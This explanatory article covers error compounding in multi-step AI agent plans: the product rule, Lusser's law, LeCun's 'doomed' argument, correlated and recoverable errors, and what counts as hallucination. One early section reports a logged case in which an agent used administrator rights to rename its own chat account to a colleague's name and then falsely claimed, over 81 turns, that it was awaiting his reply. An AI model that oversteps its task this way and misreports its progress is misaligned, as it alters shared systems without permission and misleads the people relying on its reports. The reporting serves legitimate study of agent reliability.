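# How errors compound in multi-step AI agent plans, and the part hallucination plays

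## Agents, plans, steps and hallucinations

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running programs, browsing websites or sending messages, and reading the result of each before continuing. A long task takes many actions, and each carries some chance of error. Errors compound when those chances add up over the task, so that an agent can get nearly every action right and still fail to deliver the result. Hallucination, the production of plausible but false output, is one source of these errors. Because the output is plausible, the error may go unnoticed, and later actions can depend on it.

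*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software company with a chat server, a code host and colleagues whose replies came from a language model. One task required the agent to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then clone (copy) the repository and start a server. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one failed attempt at this task, by an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model, from its released log.

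The agent had administrator rights in the chat. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people of that name. The agent guessed an address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, but all four attempts failed. It then sent a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns, it answered every prompt to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had not cloned the repository, and its account was still named Alex Turner.

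Xu and colleagues' own short account differs in one detail. They describe the agent renaming another user, but the log, which is more reliable, shows it renaming itself. Nova Pro was also a weak model even then. It completed 3 of the 175 tasks, while the best model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30%. The case therefore doesn't show how often agents fail. It is useful because the whole sequence is on record and because the damage came from the way the steps connected. As Wang and colleagues point out, no single step in it is a familiar model error.

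### The loop, the context and the step

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a command. The agent in the simulated company had a command line, a Python session and a web browser.

In each turn of the loop, the harness (the software around the model) builds a prompt from the history of actions and results plus the latest observation, such as a text version of the current web page. The model reads the prompt and writes the next action. The harness carries out the action, records the result, and starts the loop again.

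The text that the model reads at each turn is its context. The model has only this text and its training to go on, and much of the context is its own earlier output. A mistake at turn ten can come back as input at turn eleven, with nothing to mark it as a mistake. By the time the Nova Pro agent wrote its fiftieth message about waiting for Alex, its history held forty-nine others. On long tasks the history outgrows the space available, and the harness may then replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only appears later. Worse, a summary can change what a detail means. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

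Researchers differ on whether the term "agent" includes the harness. Wang and colleagues include it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, and treats the harness separately. The broader definition suits a study of failure, since a fault in either part can make a run fail.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. A step is harder to define, but for calculations about errors it has to be something that someone could judge right or wrong, such as a lookup, a tool call or a decision. Xu and colleagues instead count the number of times the harness calls the model, which is easier. The two counts can differ widely. The renamed-account run contains 98 agent actions, but only two of them, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. The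 81 waiting turns make the run much longer but contain hardly any new decisions.

The number of steps a task requires is a property of the task, but the number a run takes also depends on how the run goes. This matters for any claim that longer runs fail more often. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, as Wang and colleagues note, and the extra length is then a result of the errors and doesn't explain them. Xu and colleagues' results show this pattern across models. Gemini 2.0 Flash took an average of 40 steps per task, against 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and completed about a third as many tasks. In its runs, the researchers found it stuck in loops or exploring aimlessly.

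### Planning and execution

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong steps or because it carried out the right ones badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In its example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. An agent with that plan can still copy a price wrongly or lose track of which flight had the free suitcase.

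Models can make mistakes on a long task even when they have a perfect plan. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed. They supplied a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, and at each turn an instruction named the word whose number the model should add to a running total. The models still made mistakes as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues therefore dispute the view that execution is the easy part, which often leads people to conclude that a model cannot reason when it fails on a long task. Predicting whether a long task will succeed also requires knowing the error rate in execution.

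In the renamed-account run, the agent failed both at choosing steps and at carrying them out. Renaming an account to reach its owner was a bad choice, because the agent could have searched the directory. Writing to Alex was a sensible step, but the agent wrote to the wrong person.

Agents also differ in when they plan. Some write a complete plan before the first action and then follow it. Others choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Many systems combine the two, writing a full plan and revising it when something goes wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, the choice among these designs depends mostly on how predictable the surroundings are. A complete plan works well if what was true at the start is still true at the twentieth step. If it isn't, the agent has committed to steps it may be unable to carry out.

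*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they reconsider their plan after every result. On questions answered by querying data sources, agents that made a full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned step by step. They also used two to three times fewer tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The result covers well-defined data tasks and does not settle how the two approaches would compare in less predictable settings.

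Both designs can let errors spread. A false assumption in a complete plan can affect every step that follows. Step-by-step planning gives the agent repeated chances to notice such an assumption, but each new decision can also be wrong, and the agent makes it while reading a history that may already contain the error. The agent may still miss these chances. In the renamed-account run, the harness asked for one action at a time, so the agent could have changed course at any of the 81 waiting turns.

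### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has had several meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Later work often checked the output against facts about the world instead of a source document.

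The same sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model is asked where he lives and answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions might not, because the answer is true.

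Liu and colleagues' remedy is for evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. Output is then a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that standard. For an agent, the standard can be the current observable state of its environment, including files, accounts and messages. That state changes during a run, so a judge needs the history of the run as well as the sentence being judged. For example, "The repository is on this machine" is false before the agent clones the repository and true afterwards.

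Other definitions of agent hallucination are broader. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for it, includes any action that is unfaithful to the instructions, the history of the run or the current observations, such as repeating a finished step. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) goes further and includes all "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfidence in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. Under this definition, almost any mistake by an agent is a hallucination, so asking what hallucination adds to ordinary error becomes pointless.

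A narrower definition keeps that question open. It counts output as hallucination if it is plausible but false, or if nothing in the model's instructions or observations supports it. The second condition goes slightly beyond Liu and colleagues, who would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown. It is useful for agents because an invented file path that happens to exist comes from the same process as one that does not, and the next invented path may not exist.

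Hallucination differs from three other kinds of error, as hypothetical versions of the repository task show. If the agent reports an address that Alex never sent, it has hallucinated. If Alex sends two addresses and marks one as out of date, but the agent clones the old one, it has made a wrong choice despite having the right information. If Alex sends one address and the agent drops the last part, it has misread a result. If the chat server confirms delivery but loses the message, the tool has failed.

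Wang and colleagues make similar distinctions in the scheme they used to label 95 failed runs of other agent systems, and they say that the kind of error was the hardest thing to label. This is understandable, because a misread result usually leads to a false statement, which looks like a hallucination to anyone who sees only the statement. The false content comes from a real observation if the agent misread a result, but has no source if the agent hallucinated.

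The renamed-account run contains at least two of these kinds of error, and arguably three. It began with a wrong choice when the agent altered the directory instead of searching it, and Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure there. Nothing the agent had read supported the addresses it guessed, so they border on hallucination, though a person might also try a likely address to see whether it works. The clearest hallucination is the claim in the 81 waiting messages that Alex Turner had received a question, when he had received none. The agent kept repeating this claim partly because it overlooked the conversation header, which showed whom it was writing to, and the duplicate name in the directory. Nothing in the record points to a tool fault, since the chat software renamed the account the agent told it to rename and delivered the message to the person whose conversation was open.

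When the guessed addresses failed, the agent moved on to something else. The message to Mike Chen went through with no error message, so the run continued as though the step had succeeded. An error like this, which triggers no failure message or check, is a silent error. Hallucinations can easily become silent errors because they look like the correct output they replace, though a wrong choice or a misread result can go unnoticed just as easily.

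In another task from the simulated company, some steps depended on others. The agent had to move unfinished work items to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, clone a repository and measure how much of its code the tests covered, then share a summary report and revise it after feedback from a manager. In the run Xu and colleagues describe, the agent did the first two parts correctly and cloned the repository, but it failed to run the coverage measurement and completed neither the report nor the revision. It received half of the available points.

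When does a small error rate per step make a long task unreliable, and what does hallucination add? An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps is mostly dependable on a five-step task. On a task of several hundred steps, its reliability depends on how many of those steps have to be right and whether it finds out about a mistake while it can still undo it.

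## The arithmetic of a chain in which every step must succeed

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and attempts the task 10,000 times. On average, 9,900 runs get through the first step without an error. Each later step goes wrong in 1% of the runs that remain, which leaves 9,801 after the second step and about 9,703 after the third. About 95% of the runs are still free of errors after five steps, but only about 5% are after 300.

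To put this generally, let p₁ be the probability that the first step is right, p₂ the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on up to pₙ, the probability that the last step is right given that all the earlier ones were. The probability that all n steps are right is then the product:

P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This equation holds for any sequence of events, because each factor is conditional on the steps before it. Developers rarely know these conditional probabilities, but they can more easily measure how often an agent gets a step right when it attempts that step alone. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, each conditional probability equals the accuracy measured for that step alone, and developers can multiply those accuracies. If every step also has the same accuracy p, the product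 for n steps is pⁿ.

This is only the chance of a run without errors. It is also the chance of completing the task if any single error makes it fail.

The calculation assumes that the agent is equally accurate at every step, that errors are independent, so one makes another neither more nor less likely, and that a run that contains a mistake cannot later recover. Sinha and colleagues derive pⁿ from the same assumptions, which they take from a 2023 argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that language models are "doomed", and they offer the result only as a guide to intuition. In their running-sum experiment, however, accuracy fell as the task went on.

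### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) reports that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early in the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. By this account, Lusser joined as a consultant and quickly worked out why good parts were not enough. If a machine needs all its parts to work, its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities, and the product of many numbers slightly below one can be small.

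The story is probably too neat. It credits the V-1 to Wernher von Braun's group, which built the rival V-2. Lusser was himself one of the V-1's designers. The rule is also elementary probability, and other engineers were using it by the time Lusser's work on reliability was circulating in the United States. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a handbook written for the US Air Force, cites a 1953 paper by Lusser for the example of a device with 100 parts, each 99% reliable, which works 36.5% of the time. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, Carhart (1952) had already calculated that a missile with 50 components that were each 99% reliable would succeed 60% of the time, and one with 300 would succeed 5% of the time.

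Carhart also worried about losing warheads. Air forces generally accepted that about 5% of flights by piloted aircraft would be aborted. With atomic missiles, the same rate would mean losing a twentieth of the warhead stockpile, since crews could rarely recover the warhead from a failed missile.

The assumption of no recovery suits a missile, because nobody can repair it in flight. Carhart contrasted the missile with a piloted aircraft, which carries standby equipment and a copilot. An agent is arguably closer to the aircraft, since it may notice an error during the run.

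A longer or more complicated process can still be more reliable than a simpler one. Henney and colleagues criticised engineers who responded to Lusser's numbers by demanding simpler equipment. Their example was a three-stage amplifier that is barely powerful enough for its job. Adding a fourth stage, and using the spare power for feedback that stabilises the output, makes the amplifier more complex but also more reliable. The n in the formula counts only the parts whose failure would, by itself, make the whole system fail. Likewise, an agent that takes ten extra steps to check its work has not necessarily added ten more ways to fail.

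### Success over longer chains

The table gives the probability of getting through a chain without an error, under all three assumptions.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

People often use the 95% row to explain why agents are harder to build than systems that answer one question at a time. A model that seems good because it answers 95% of questions correctly will still fail about 40% of the time if it has to be right ten times in a row, and it will almost never succeed if it has to be right a hundred times in a row.

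The figure of 37% appears twice in the table, for 100 steps at 99% and for 1,000 steps at 99.9%. Ten steps at 90% come close, at 35%. In all three cases the chain is just long enough for the agent to make one error on average. To see why this gives nearly the same answer each time, write ε for the error rate per step, so that ε = 1 − p. For small ε, the natural logarithm of 1 − ε is close to −ε, and so

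pⁿ = e^(n ln(1 − ε)) ≈ e^(−εn).

A run of n steps contains εn errors on average. When εn equals one, the chance that a run has no errors is about e^(−1), or 37%. Some runs have none because others have two or more.

The approximation is always slightly too high, but the gap is small when the error rate is small. For 100 steps at 99% success per step, it gives 36.8%, while the exact value is 36.6%. For 20 steps at 90%, it gives 13.5%, while the exact value is 12.2%.

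It also shows why compounding is easy to miss in short tests. As long as εn is well below one, the chance of failure is close to εn itself, so errors seem only to add up. Five steps with a 1% error rate fail about 5% of the time. As the chain grows, the success rate drops quickly, and two agents that look almost the same over five steps can differ greatly over a hundred. The agents in the last two rows of the table would succeed 95% and 99.5% of the time over five steps, but 37% and 90% of the time over a hundred.

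Another way to describe the same curve is by its hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Under the three assumptions the hazard rate is always ε, so an agent that has completed 90 steps correctly is as likely to fail on the 91st as it was on the first. Henney and colleagues give the equivalent law for electronic equipment, in which a device's chance of failing does not depend on its age. They also report that vacuum tubes were most likely to fail in their first 50 or 100 hours of use and followed the law only after that.

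### How accurate each step must be

A developer who needs a particular success rate can use the rule in reverse. If s is the success rate required over n steps, then pⁿ = s, and the accuracy required at each step is

p = s^(1/n).

To succeed half the time over 100 steps, an agent needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.3%, or one error in 145 steps. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs about 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 steps. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% therefore requires cutting the per-step error rate by a factor of almost 70.

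When the required success rate is high, a simple shortcut is to divide the tolerable chance of failure equally among the steps. Carhart's missile could fail 5% of the time, so if it had five major components, each could fail 1% of the time. If he divided it into 50 smaller components, each could fail only 0.1% of the time. Lusser's example in the Air Force handbook puts an even stricter limit on each component. If a device with 400 components must work 80% of the time, each can fail only about one time in 1,800.

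Carhart's two answers describe the same missile, and the permitted failure rate changed only because he divided the missile into more parts. An agent's per-step accuracy likewise means little unless one knows what counts as a step. Suppose an agent completes 99% of its subtasks, and each subtask takes ten tool calls, all of which have to be right. Its accuracy per call must then be about 99.9%. Applying the 99% figure to every tool call would predict far too many failures.

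*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that works through a problem in N steps, checks each result, tries again if the check rejects it, and keeps the first result that passes. A check can pass a wrong result, and the system then builds on it. The paper shows that to keep the whole process's probability of failure to at most δ, the share of wrong results among those that pass must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). This is the earlier formula for required accuracy, written in terms of errors. For 100 steps and a 5% chance of failure, it allows about one wrong result in every 1,950 that pass.

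The proof assumes only a limit on the error rate at each step that holds whatever correct results came before, so the steps need not be independent. Multiplying the conditional probabilities then gives a minimum chance of success. A system must meet the threshold to have a guarantee in the worst case, but one that can repair its earlier mistakes may manage with less accurate checks.

### How long a chain can be

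Solving the same equation for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to one half at 68.97 steps, so an agent completes 50.5% of 68-step tasks and slightly under 50% of 69-step tasks. Half the runs have failed by step 69, but the first error comes at step 100 on average because a minority of very long error-free runs raises the average.

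When the per-step error rate ε is small, the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls to one half after about ln(2)/ε, or 0.69/ε, steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that number of steps. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the chance of success first drops below one half at 139 steps, and at 99.75% it does so at 277.

Sinha and colleagues draw an encouraging lesson from the product rule, which people usually quote as bad news about agents. They point out that the same gain in accuracy adds many more steps when an agent is already accurate. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the length of task an agent can complete half the time, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. For a small gain, the added length is about ln(2)/ε² times the gain, where ε is the per-step error rate.

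This is why they think tests made up of short questions can mislead. Suppose four successive models have accuracies of 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%. Each improvement is half the size of the one before, so progress would appear to stall on a chart of test scores. Yet the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing doubles each time, rising from 69 steps to 555.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how hard each halving is to achieve. In *Component Failure Effect on Systems*, a paper on the reliability of the Saturn rocket's S-IV stage, Parkhill and Pauperas (1963) recall that improving every component at first brought large gains for little money, but the cost of further gains rose exponentially as the components improved. If each halving of an agent's error rate also took more effort than the last, the feasible length could grow slowly despite the favourable formula.

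The number of steps an agent can handle depends as much on the required success rate as on its accuracy. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent can handle 68 steps if it needs to succeed half the time, but only 22 for 80% success, ten for 90%, and one for 99%. The ratios between these lengths are nearly the same for any accurate agent. The length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50%, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32.

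Researchers can test the rule without measuring any single step by comparing success rates at two task lengths. Making a task ten times as long, with steps of the same kind, should raise the success rate to the tenth power, so an agent that completes 90% of ten-step tasks should complete about 35% of hundred-step tasks. If it does much better or much worse, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. A success rate at only one length can't test the rule, because some per-step accuracy will always fit it. For example, an agent that completes half of its 500-step tasks fits a per-step accuracy of 99.86%, even if it makes many more errors than that and repairs most of them.

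### A ten-step business trip

Real tasks mix easy steps with hard ones. Suppose an agent has to book a business trip. The invented figures below give its accuracy at each step, given that the earlier steps were right.

| Step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read the date, time and place of the meeting from the invitation | 99% |
| Look up the employer's spending limits | 99% |
| Find the flights that arrive in time | 98% |
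| Choose a flight by price, travel time and baggage allowance | 90% |
| Enter the traveller's details | 99% |
| Pay for the flight | 99% |
| Choose a hotel near the meeting and within the limit | 95% |
| Book the hotel for the right nights | 98% |
| Book a car to meet the flight | 99% |
| Add the bookings to the traveller's calendar | 99% |

Multiplying the ten success rates gives a 77.3% chance that the agent gets every step right. Nine of the ten steps each succeed at least 95% of the time, yet nearly one trip in four contains a mistake.

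The average accuracy is 97.5%, and using that figure for all ten steps would give 77.6%, which is slightly too high. Using the average always overestimates the success rate when the accuracies differ, because the product for a given average is largest when they are all equal. The error is small here but grows when one step is very poor. If nine steps always succeed and one works half the time, the average is 95%, and using it for all ten steps would give a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%.

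Carhart repeated the old saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. The weakest link in the trip is choosing flights, and unless the agent gets better at that, its success rate for the whole trip cannot exceed 90%, however well it does everything else. The product rule puts the rate well below 90%, because the other nine steps can also fail.

The rule also shows which steps are most worth improving. Halving the error rate in choosing a flight, from 10% to 5%, would raise the success rate of the whole trip from 77.3% to 81.6%. Making all six of the 99% steps perfect would raise it only slightly more, to 82.1%, so a developer with limited time should start with choosing a flight.

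Parkhill and Pauperas reached a similar conclusion about the Saturn rocket, but added that the links in their chain did not all have to be equally strong, because they differed in stress and importance. For each component, the engineers estimated how likely it was to fail and how likely that failure was to destroy the stage. They set the second figure at 100% if the loss was certain, 50% if it was probable and 10% if it was possible, then ranked the components by the two figures combined.

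In the trip example, paying for the flight and adding the bookings to the calendar both have an error rate of 1%. A failed payment leaves the traveller without a seat, but a missing calendar entry might spoil only one trip in ten. This method therefore gives the payment step ten times the weight of the calendar step, while the product rule gives them equal weight.

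## What changes when errors are linked, uneven or recoverable

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, brought the product rule into the debate about language models. He made the argument in March 2023, in an opening statement at a New York University debate on whether such models need sensory grounding, and then posted it as a thread. It concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree in which some branches are correct answers. If each token has a probability e of leaving the correct branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training can reduce e but cannot remove the exponential decline.

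LeCun added in the slides for a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The trade site PPC Land reported that he was still calling these models "doomed" in September 2025.

His formula is pⁿ with tokens in place of steps. An agent may write thousands of tokens in a single step, so an error rate per token is little help in estimating the error rate per step unless one knows which tokens matter.

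On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called independence between errors "a very strong assumption", but his argument doesn't need it. Suppose that, however well an answer has gone so far, the next token always has a probability of at least e of permanently ruining it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities then gives an n-token answer a chance of success no higher than (1 − e)ⁿ, even if the errors are linked. If the chance of ruin merely stays small, the decline is slower but still exponential. To avoid exponential decline, that chance has to shrink towards zero as the answer grows.

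Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that error does not simply grow with length, citing "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model may reach a wrong answer partway through and then correct it, so the chance of a right final answer can rise as the text gets longer. Later measurements support the objection. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first and so writes far more tokens, completed over 100.

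The objection doesn't make LeCun's formula false. If his correct branches include every text that ends in the right answer, a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it is still on a correct branch. In that case, e covers only the mistakes that the model never corrects, and the formula doesn't specify how common those are.

### A defence from imitation learning

LeCun's defenders gave a reason to expect that models will rarely recover from their errors. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commenter called Razied, who points out that models learn from text written by people, which rarely contains the kinds of mistake that models make. Suppose a model writing a chess commentary states that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. The text is now unlike any chess book, and the model moves even further from what it has learned by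 continuing as if the statement were true. Razied thought the cure would be a huge collection of models' mistakes with their corrections, and doubted that anyone would ever produce one.

A commenter on the post reports trying the chess example on GPT-4. It played legally and decently for about thirty moves, longer than GPT-3.5 had, then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal.

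Another comment gives a mathematical version of the defence. If a model's text differs from human text by a fixed statistical amount per token, the probability that a human would write the model's passage falls exponentially with length, relative to a typical human passage of the same length. But improbable text need not be wrong. As one reply points out, someone imitating a person's thinking need not reproduce that person's exact words. Similarly, two competent engineers would write different reports on the same bridge, and the longer the reports, the less likely each engineer would be to write the other's.

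Razied describes a real way for one mistake to cause others, but he limits his account to systems that learn by pure imitation. Developers can now collect mistakes and corrections from a model's own attempts. *ReflectPO* (2026), for example, presents a training method that includes runs in which the agent recovers from an error. How often agents recover therefore has to be measured.

### How much linked errors can matter

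If errors aren't assumed to be independent, the accuracy of each step does not determine the success rate of the whole chain. Suppose a chain has 69 steps and each goes right in 99% of runs, so that each step goes wrong in 100 out of 10,000 runs. The chain succeeds in 99% of runs if all the errors fall in the same 100 runs, but in only 31% if no two errors fall in the same run.

In the best case, all the errors fall in the same 100 runs and the other 9,900 are flawless, a success rate of 99%. The rate can't be higher, because the first step alone fails in 100 runs.

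In the worst case, no run contains more than one error. The 69 steps then spoil 69 × 100 = 6,900 different runs and leave 3,100 flawless, a success rate of 31%. No arrangement can do worse, because 6,900 errors cannot spoil more than 6,900 runs. For n steps with an error rate of ε each, the same reasoning gives

1 − nε ≤ P(all n steps right) ≤ 1 − ε,

with zero as the lower limit once nε exceeds one. For 100 steps at 99%, the success rate could be anything from 0% to 99%.

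If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 69 steps without one is 50%, which is closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. The chance is higher if errors cluster in the same runs, and lower if one error makes others in the same run less likely. Clustering seems more likely for agents, since a misunderstood instruction or a broken tool can spoil many steps of one run and none of another. The opposite pattern would require an agent to become more accurate after a mistake.

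The 99% in this example is the accuracy per step averaged over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. If an agent makes more errors once its history contains some, as Sinha and colleagues found, the extra errors occur in runs that already had one, so they lower the average accuracy per step without changing the share of flawless runs. They do harm when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

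When errors are linked, accuracy can also fall as the task grows. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an accuracy cliff on repetitive tasks, typically at lengths of around 10 to 300, far below the models' context limits. The researchers explain the cliff with a model in which whether each position in the output is correct affects every other position. Without those links, the explanatory model gives the ordinary exponential decline in accuracy, even if some positions are harder than others. The researchers say that the structure of language models motivated this explanation but does not prove it.

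Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different mechanism in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They studied arithmetic and similar tasks, and argue that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token counts, until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. In tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, it closely matched measured accuracy on many tasks, but not all. If they are right, the error rate on such tasks is not constant, because noise can build up well before the model makes a visible mistake.

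The kind of output may matter too. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves that, for idealised tasks, accumulated error has an upper limit when each token depends mainly on its neighbours and a lower limit when tokens depend on others far away. He treats code as an example of the first case and creative writing as an example of the second. An agent's work mixes both kinds of dependence, since it may write a short command whose correctness depends on a decision it made fifty steps earlier.

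### When some runs are easier than others

Suppose that half of all runs are easy, with 100% accuracy at every step, and the other half are harder, with 98%. The average accuracy per step is 99%, and the errors within each run are independent. Over 100 steps, the success rate is

½ × 1¹⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.50 + 0.07 = 57%.

If every run had 99% accuracy per step, the success rate over 100 steps would be 37%. The gap widens as plans get longer. At 1,000 steps, the mixed group still succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 0.004% for the uniform group.

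This happens because hard runs tend to fail earlier. At the first step, half the runs are hard and the overall chance of error is 1%. After 100 steps, only 12% of the surviving runs are hard, so the chance of error at the next step has fallen to about 0.23%. The hazard rate falls because fewer of the remaining runs are hard, even though no run has become more reliable.

Because pⁿ is a convex function of p (its curve bends upwards), the average of pⁿ over different runs is never below pⁿ at the average p. The errors are also linked in this case, since a mistake early in a run is a sign that the run is a hard one.

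A mixture like this can mislead anyone who tests the product rule by comparing two task lengths. The mixed group completes 90.9% of ten-step tasks. Raising that to the tenth power predicts 38% for 100 steps, well below the true 57%, even though every run follows the rule exactly. A slower-than-exponential decline is weak evidence that agents repair their errors, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. This matters when fitting curves to measured success rates, which pool tasks of very different difficulty.

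Runs of the same task can also differ. Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and these rarely recovered. Derailment was not clearly linked to the context filling up. Chen and colleagues conclude that treating errors as compounding independently is a useful null model, and that the likelier alternative is a split between good runs and disasters. Average accuracy per step would not describe either group well.

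### When some steps matter more than others

Differences in accuracy between the steps of a single run have the opposite effect. As in the business trip, they lower the chance of getting every step right for a given average accuracy. Two independent steps with accuracies a + d and a − d both succeed with probability a² − d², which is less than a² unless d is zero. Replacing any two unequal accuracies with their average therefore raises the chance of getting every step right, which is highest when all the steps are equally accurate.

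One very hard step can make a plan fail even when the average success rate per step is high. If 100 steps average 99% but one of them succeeds only half the time, the other 99 must average about 99.5%. The whole plan then succeeds at most 30% of the time, compared with 37% when all the steps are equally reliable. In the extreme case, 99 steps always succeed and one always fails, so the plan never works even though the average is still 99%.

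On the other hand, not every error ruins a task. If only ten of the 100 steps can do so, and each is 99% accurate, the success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their reply to LeCun on this idea. They divide tokens into a small number of "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

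P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds. They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so the result depends mainly on how k grows with the length of the text. The table gives some illustrative values, with an error rate of 1% for key tokens and zero for the rest.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
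|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is key | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Ten more for each tenfold increase, starting from 20 | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| Always 20 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues argue for the last three patterns, in which key tokens become rarer as the text grows. However, they rely most on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as small and stable. A stable share belongs in the second row, where the decline is slower but still exponential. Their evidence for a fixed number of key tokens is a method that compresses context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% accuracy. This shows that a model can do without most of the earlier text, but it doesn't show that a longer task brings no new decisions.

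They admit that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that their curves are arguments from supporting evidence. But they do establish that LeCun's conclusion depends on how the number of consequential choices grows, which a single error rate per token cannot show.

The 90% figure assumes that an agent's ten decisive steps are as accurate as its other steps, but they may well be harder, and Arbuzov and colleagues expect a much higher error rate for key tokens. If an agent makes one error per 100 steps on average, and all its errors fall on the ten decisive steps, each of those is 90% accurate. The success rate is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, slightly lower than if all 100 steps were decisive and equally accurate. If only half of the errors fall on the decisive steps, each of those is 95% accurate and the success rate is 60%. A developer therefore needs to know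 where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

### When the agent can repair an error

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford University website, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether his assumptions describe the systems people run. These often include a verifier, such as a program that checks each line of a proof and lets the model go back and try again. Miranda proposes using data on success at different lengths to test LeCun's formula against a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. The post reports no results from this test.

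In the two-state chain, the share of runs on track does not decline exponentially as the task gets longer, because no error is permanent. Suppose that at each step 3% of on-track runs go off track and half of off-track runs return. The two flows balance when about 94% of runs are on track, since 3% of 94 is close to half of 6. The share then stays at about 94% however long the task is.

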